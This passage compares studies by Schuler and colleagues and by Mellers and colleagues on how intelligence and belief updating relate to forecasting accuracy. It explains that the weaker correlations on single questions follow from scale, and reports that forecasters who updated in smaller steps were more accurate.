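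Most of the difference between the associations of 0.06 and 0.23 is a matter of scale. Schuler and colleagues analyzed people's scores on single questions, which depend mostly on luck, while Mellers and colleagues averaged each person's scores over a mean of 121 questions. In the Mellers data, one standard deviation on Raven's matrices goes with 0.07 standardized points on a typical question, close to 0.06. Even a perfect measure of forecasting skill would correlate only about 0.27 with a single score (the square root of 0.074). The rescoring is therefore compatible with the original result for intelligence, though 0.06 is an upper limit and the association for any particular test may be weaker.

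(Schuler and colleagues list the GJP study of 743 forecasters as having used a score that fills in missing days with the average of other people's scores. Mellers and colleagues describe a plain average of each person's own forecasts.)

By the same conversion, the correlation of 0.49 between belief updating and accuracy should be about 0.14 on single questions, but the association for update frequency was 0.06 at most. This sample was much broader, and the researchers may have counted updates differently. The size of updates was more strongly associated with accuracy. People who changed their forecasts in smaller steps were more accurate on every score, with associations of 0.24 to 0.28. Schuler and colleagues explain that forecasters need to make large changes mainly when their first estimate was wrong.
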